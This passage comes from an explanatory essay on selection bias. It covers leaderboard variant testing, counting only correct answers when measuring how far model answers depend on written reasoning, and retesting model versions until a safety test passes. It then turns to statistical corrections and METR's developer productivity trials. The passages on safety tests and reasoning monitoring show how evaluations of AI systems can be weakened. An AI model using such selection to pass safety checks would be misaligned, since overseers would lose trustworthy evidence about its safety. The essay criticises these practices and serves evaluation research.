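| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

When the variants differ a lot, most of the advantage is real, and private testing has helped the developer find a better model. But the published score is too high in every row. The organisers' reply also does not apply to the two identical models, whose scores differed only by luck.

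This selection doesn't affect votes that arrive after a model's release. If a variant wins with 3,000 votes and then collects another 27,000, the early votes make up a tenth of the total, so the bonus shrinks to a tenth of its original size. But early scores attract the most attention, because people want to know how good a model is when it comes out.

The public also cannot see the losing variants' scores. As with unpublished negative drug trials, readers therefore cannot tell how large a correction to make. A leaderboard score of 1300 is better evidence from a developer that tested one model than from a developer that tested 27.

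### Counting only the correct answers

Researchers sometimes choose which of a model's answers to count after the test. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers want to know whether the answer depends on that reasoning. If it does, people can read the reasoning to find out what the model is doing. One common method is to change or delete part of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Researchers may then count only the questions that the model answered correctly before the change, because a switch from one wrong answer to another is hard to interpret.

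Pan and Pan treat counting only correct answers as a form of selection. By the covariance identity, this will raise the measured dependence on the reasoning if the model's correct answers depend on it more, on average, than its incorrect ones.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and its answer depends on the written reasoning in 50 of them.

| Answers | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
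| Depend on the reasoning | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Do not depend on it | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The measure is 50% over all 100 answers and 67% (40 of 60) among the correct ones. Filtering for correct answers raises the measure by 17 points without any change in the model.

Keeping only correct answers could also lower the measured dependence on reasoning. A model might answer easy questions from memory and use its reasoning only on hard ones, which it often gets wrong. Correct answers would then depend on the reasoning less than answers in general do.

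The size of the gap depends on the model's accuracy:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × (measure among correct answers − measure among wrong answers).

In the example, the measure is 67% among correct answers and 25% among wrong ones. Multiplying that 42-point difference by 0.4 gives the gap of 17 points. A small gap can therefore reflect a much larger difference between correct and wrong answers. If a model were right 80% of the time, a gap of seven points would mean a difference of 35 points.

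The filter can also spoil a comparison between models. Suppose a second model's answers also depend on its reasoning half the time, with the same 42-point difference between correct and wrong answers, but it is right 90% of the time. By the same formula, its gap is only about four points. The two models are equal when every answer counts, but after filtering, the less accurate one scores 67% and the other 54%. Someone comparing successive models might conclude that their reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide to their answers, when the models were only making fewer mistakes.

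Correctness can be a collider as well. A model may get a question right because it remembers the answer or because it reasons well. Even if memory and good reasoning are unrelated across all questions, they will usually be negatively related among the correct answers, because a model that did not remember the answer must have found it some other way. A researcher who looked only at correct answers might think memorising makes models reason badly.

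A study of how models arrive at correct answers can leave out the wrong ones. But people who want to read a model's reasoning mostly want to catch mistakes and misconduct, so they need to know how far they can trust the reasoning when something has gone wrong. Excluding wrong answers removes many of those cases.

### When the test decides which model people see

Developers also use tests to choose which version of a model to release. They train many versions and release the one that scores highest. Suppose ten versions have true scores with a standard deviation of two points, and the test adds random error of the same size. The version that scores highest will be about 4.4 points above the average, but only half of that lead is real, so on a second test that played no part in the choice it would lead by about 2.2 points. A reader who knew how much the versions varied could adjust the score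 downward, but developers rarely publish that information or say how many versions they tried.

The test also becomes worse at telling released models apart. If every developer releases only versions that score at least 80%, the scores of released models cover a narrow range, and luck accounts for a larger share of the remaining differences. Range restriction weakened the link between revision and exam marks in the same way. A low correlation among released models between test scores and some other measure of quality would therefore be poor evidence that the test had been a bad guide to which version to release.

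A test result loses the most information when a developer keeps trying until a model passes. Suppose a safety test passes 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. If a developer tests one model once and it passes, the result favours "safe" over "unsafe" by 9.5 to 1. Now suppose the developer can make up to 20 versions, either all safe or all unsafe, and release the first that passes. If the versions pass or fail independently, the chance of at least one pass is 88% when they are unsafe and almost 100% when they are safe. A pass then favours "safe" by only about 1.1 to 1.

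Developers should still act on a failed test, because if they find the cause and fix it, the next version may really be safer. But a developer who made small changes until a version passed by luck would report the same result. When models must pass a test to be released, every released model has passed, just as every fish in Eddington's net was too big to slip through.

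## What can be done about selection, and at what price?

If a developer published the score of every version it had tested, readers could correct for the choice of the best one. Few datasets come with such a record. Readers cannot tell from the included cases alone why the others are missing, so any remedy needs outside information or an assumption. Some remedies work on existing data, while others take more effort because somebody has to set them up before the data are collected.

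### Reweighting

A researcher who knows each case's chance of inclusion can count the case once for every member of the population it represents. Suppose a sample contains 60 people with some trait, who each had a 0.12 chance of inclusion, and 40 people without it, who each had a 0.08 chance. Then 60 / 0.12 = 500 and 40 / 0.08 = 500, so the corrected share is 50% instead of 60%. In general, if π_i is the chance of inclusion for case i, the corrected average is

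Σ(x_i / π_i) / Σ(1 / π_i),

where both sums cover the included cases. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. Dividing by the length of each hospital stay, as in the ward example, was a special case.

Researchers who didn't design the sample themselves have to estimate each person's chance of being included, usually by comparing the sample with a census or a better survey. Van Alten and colleagues built their weights for UK Biobank this way, and *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* reports that weighting for volunteering also raised heritability estimates.

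Adjusting for recorded traits assumes that, among people who share those traits, inclusion is unrelated to the outcome. The Census Bureau's survey still overestimated vaccine uptake after adjusting for education and race, which suggests that something unrecorded also affected who answered.

Weighting also assumes that everyone had some chance of inclusion, which *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025) writes as π_i > 0 for every member of the population. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) calls this an idealisation, because most surveys have a few "hardcore nonrespondents" who effectively never answer. Suppose they make up 10% of a population, and 20% of them have some trait, compared with 50% of everyone else. The true share is 47%. Even perfect weights for the people who might answer give an estimate of 50%, which is three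 points too high, and nothing in the sample shows the error.

Very small chances of selection also make estimates imprecise. If half of a population of 1,000 enters the data with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.01, the sample will contain about 450 people from the first half and five from the second. Each of those five is weighted to represent 100 people, so one more or one fewer with the trait moves the overall estimate by ten percentage points. By Kish's measure, the 455 cases are only as precise as 20 random draws.

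*Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026) tested a scenario with the same two rates. Some weights were up to 681,289 times as large as others, and the weighted estimate was off by six percentage points even when the weighting model had the right structure. Stratification, which averages cases within groups and combines the groups in their known proportions, was off by less than 0.01 points. The paper attributes the problem to groups that barely overlap. But weights based on the two rates would differ by a factor of only 90, so the estimated chances of selection were probably wrong as well. The effective sample size, a common warning sign, did not reveal the problem because it was still 93.5% of the actual size, far above the 50% at which the paper advises abandoning weights.

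### Heckman's correction

Weights cannot correct for unrecorded traits that affect both inclusion and the outcome. The economist James Heckman proposed a method for that case in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979). It uses two equations, one for the outcome and one for inclusion:

Y = Xβ + ε

S = 1 if Zγ + u > 0, and S = 0 otherwise.

Here X stands for the recorded traits that predict the outcome Y, and Z for those that predict inclusion. The coefficients β and γ measure how much each trait matters, and ε and u cover everything unrecorded. If ε and u are correlated, the people in the data have unusual values of ε, and an ordinary regression on those people will be biased.

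Heckman assumed that ε and u jointly follow a bell curve. Let r be their correlation and σ the standard deviation of ε, and set the standard deviation of u to 1. The average outcome among included cases is then

E[Y | X, Z, S = 1] = Xβ + r × σ × λ(Zγ), where λ(c) = φ(c) / Φ(c).

Φ(c) is the probability of inclusion and φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at c. The last term of the average is the selection gap for people with those traits. The researcher first estimates γ from everyone, including the people whose outcomes are missing, then calculates λ for each included person and adds it to the regression as a predictor. The method requires the traits of the excluded people, so it does not work on truncated data.

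Women's wages are the standard example. A woman without a job has no wage, so the model concerns the wage an employer would offer her. Suppose 80% of women without young children work, compared with 50% of women with them, and average offers are the same for both groups. Then λ is 0.35 for the first group and 0.80 for the second. Suppose also that the women who work earn an average of $21.40 an hour in the first group and $23.20 in the second. The $1.80 difference must come from selection, so r × σ is 1.80 / (0.80 − 0.35), or $4. The average offer is therefore 21.40 − 4 × 0.35 = $20, which is lower than the average wage in either group.

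The calculation relies on young children affecting whether a woman works, and it assumes they don't affect what employers offer her. That assumption might be false. The observed wages would fit equally well if time away from work had cut mothers' offers by $1. Selection would then have to explain a difference of $2.80, and average offers would be about $19.20 for women without young children and $18.20 for mothers.

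Without a variable that affects inclusion but not the outcome, the estimate depends on the exact curve of λ. That curve is nearly straight over much of its range, so λ is hard to separate from the other predictors in a regression. Puhani reviewed simulations of the method in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* (2000) and concluded that an ordinary regression on the included cases is often more reliable in this situation.

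Some interviewers are better than others at persuading people to take an HIV test, but an interviewer has no effect on whether a person is already infected. *Correcting HIV Prevalence Estimates for Survey Nonparticipation Using Heckman-type Selection Models* (Bärnighausen, Bor and colleagues, 2011) used these differences between interviewers to correct for people who weren't tested, and the estimated prevalence among men in Zambia rose from 12% to 21%. The correction would fail if the more persuasive interviewers worked in places with more or less HIV and the analysis did not allow for that.

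### Bounds

The economist Charles Manski studied what can be concluded from data without assuming anything about the missing people. Suppose 70% of a population responds to a survey and 60% of the respondents say yes. Those yes answers come from 42% of the population. Anywhere from none to all of the other 30% might have said yes, so the true share must lie between 42% and 72%, provided that people answered honestly.

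The width of the range equals the share of people who did not respond. A larger survey with the same response rate does not narrow it, and nobody can calculate it without knowing the response rate. For average income, the range has no upper bound, because the incomes of the people who did not respond could be arbitrarily high.

Nonresponse creates even more uncertainty when two groups are compared. Suppose 60% of respondents say yes in one town and 40% in another, and each town has a response rate of 70%. Depending on how the nonrespondents would have answered, the true share is between 42% and 72% in the first town and between 28% and 58% in the second. The share in the first town could therefore be anywhere from 44 points higher to 16 points lower than in the second.

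Sensitivity analysis can give a narrower range. If non-respondents to the first survey differ from respondents by at most ten points, the true share is between 57% and 63%. An analyst can also calculate how different non-respondents would have to be to overturn a conclusion. A majority of that population would say yes unless fewer than 27% of the non-respondents would, less than half the rate among respondents. Readers can then judge whether so large a difference is plausible, although the survey contains no evidence on that question.

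### A bound for medical prediction models

Hospitals often use prediction models trained on patients elsewhere. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, give the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which developers trained on data from three health systems before hospitals across the United States adopted it. Critics later found it generalised poorly. Liu and colleagues try to calculate in advance how large a model's average error could be in the target population.

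Their method needs full population data on at least one trait that affects selection, such as age or insurance, and only the mean and variance of the others. It reweights the patients by the fully known traits, then multiplies each patient's weight by a worst-case factor for the rest. Suppose patients with a certain combination of symptoms and outcome make up 10% of disabled patients in the data, 2% of the others and 4% overall. If nobody knows how disability relates to the known traits in the target population, the method multiplies each such patient's weight by 10 / 4 = 2.5. It treats everyone in the population as disabled for this calculation, because the combination is most common among disabled patients.

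Liu and colleagues tested this on All of Us, an American health database, by simulating selection from 255,612 participants. In 97% of the tests, the bound was at least as high as the true error or fell only a tiny amount short. The estimate from ordinary inverse probability weighting, the next best method, met that standard in 82%. But Liu and colleagues had searched for prediction tasks on which models did noticeably worse in the target population, so weighting might look better on ordinary tasks. The comparison also favors the new method because it is designed to overestimate the true error, while weighting is designed to match it.

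The bound assumes that the analyst has identified every trait that affects selection, and that every kind of patient in the population had some chance of being in the data. With small samples and strong selection, the bound can fall below the true error. Liu and colleagues provide checks for these problems and advise caution about using a model that fails them. They also compared patients from a single hospital with All of Us participants, and the bound came close to the actual error for predictions of high blood pressure and diabetes. But All of Us consists of volunteers, so it imperfectly represents the American population.

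### Recording the denominator

Even the widest bound requires a count of the missing cases. A trial registry provides one, because researchers list each trial before they know its result. Preregistration also lets readers check for selection within a study, because researchers state their main outcome and planned analysis in advance. Readers can then see whether the published result is the one the researchers set out to measure.

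*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Researchers began to register such trials in advance in 2000. Of the 30 trials before then, 17 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 later trials. About half of the later trials showed a significant improvement in some other cardiovascular outcome, so researchers could have claimed many more successes if they had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results. Registration may not explain the whole change, since new treatments also had to improve on better existing care.

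A registry helps only if somebody checks published articles against it. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered plans or protocols. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five outcomes without saying that they were new. The team sent the journals letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

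The equivalent in finance is a database that keeps the records of closed funds. For *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997), Carhart compiled one that covered American share funds from 1962 to 1993, about a third of which had disappeared by the end. But selection can also occur when funds are added to such a database. *Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) describes how companies start several funds privately and open only some to the public, with the earlier returns included in their records. While private, these funds beat others by 3.5% a year after adjusting for risk, but the advantage disappeared once they opened. Keeping the records of closed funds did not correct this bias, because the losing funds never entered the database. Evans found that leaving out each fund's earliest returns removed it.

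### Does random assignment solve the problem?

Random assignment did not correct the earlier drug trial with too many young participants, because it does not make participants resemble people outside the trial. In *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic*, He, Wang and Li (2025) imagine a trial of a pneumonia drug that enrols 70% of severely ill patients and 30% of mildly ill ones. If half of all patients are severely ill, and the drug raises the recovery rate by 30 percentage points for them and by 10 for the others, the average benefit in the population is 20 points. The trial would show a benefit of 24 points, even if it were run perfectly.

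He and colleagues show when outside data can repair this. If z is severity and Y_x is the outcome under treatment x, then

P(Y_x) = Σ P(Y_x | z, S = 1) × P(z),

where the sum covers every level of severity. The trial supplies the first factor and population records supply the second. In the example, the corrected benefit is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20 points. The formula works if severity is the only link between enrolment and the outcome. It cannot help if people stay away because they expect to benefit from the treatment and nobody has recorded those expectations.

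### METR's developer trial

METR ran into that problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes its first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on it.

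Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reproduced the 19% slowdown from the data on the trial's 246 tasks. A comparison of average hours, which gives long tasks more weight, put the slowdown at 24%. A method designed for small numbers of developers gave an interval for the 19% figure that just included zero. Lijo also calculated that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The range is wide because developers did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so the trial could estimate the average effect but not how often AI helped.

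In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer AI tools, in which 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks for $50 an hour. The following February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged the trial unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Negative numbers in the table mean that developers finished faster when they could use AI.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time | Confidence interval |
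|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Selection affected both which developers joined and which tasks they submitted. By then, many developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and more of them refused to take part. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) that they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The lower pay probably made both problems worse.

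To see the effect of withholding tasks, suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take equally long without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40, averaging 30%. If the developer submits all of the first 60 but only ten of the others, the trial will show an average saving of 17%. The covariance identity gives the same error, −9 / 0.7, or about −13 percentage points. The coin toss still gives the right answer for the 70 submitted tasks, and adding more developers who behave the same way would only make the 17% estimate more precise.

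Reweighting cannot recover the 30%, because tasks that a developer would never do without AI had no chance of entering the trial. Bounds do not help much either, since METR does not know how many tasks developers withheld, and there is no limit to how much AI might have slowed some of them down.

Selection also happened after the coin toss. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. This damages the comparison itself, because the finished tasks in the two groups may no longer be alike. Comparing only tasks that a developer would finish with or without AI raises the same difficulties as comparing always-survivors. Some developers also had trouble recording their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

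METR thinks its estimates are a likely lower bound on the time AI saves, because of the missing developers and tasks. It also thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before. The direction of the selection supports this view, but errors in the recorded times could bias the estimates either up or down. METR calls the data only very weak evidence of how much the speedup has grown.

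### How METR proposes to measure it instead

METR listed six alternatives, but each has a drawback.

| Proposal | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | Fewer people refuse or withhold tasks | They may cost more and be less like normal work |
| The same fixed task for everyone | Developers cannot withhold tasks | The task may be unlike their own work |
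| Each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More developers may refuse, and estimates are less precise |
| Records of everyday AI use | Nobody has to work without AI | There is no randomised comparison |
| Questionnaires | They are cheap and can reach many people | People misjudge how much time AI saves them |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | There are no developers to recruit | They do not show how much developers gain |

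Precise estimates already require many tasks. Lijo estimates that the first trial could reliably detect only an effect of about 25% or larger, and that detecting a 10% effect with the same design would take about 1,350 tasks.

METR has tried three of these approaches, the first shortly before it published the list. In that attempt, METR (2026) collected 5,305 records of work that seven of its technical staff had done with Claude Code, a coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, but the researcher regards these figures as a soft upper bound. The records cover only tasks that people chose to do with the agent, and they probably chose many of those tasks because they expected the agent to do them well.

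Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so selection may have distorted this result as well. METR's staff, who were more likely to respond, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

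The third attempt used a fixed task, so participants had no tasks to withhold, and let everyone use AI, so they had less reason to stay away. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. Each was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. But the result covers a single task, and because everyone had an AI model, it does not show how much either model speeds people up compared with working without AI.
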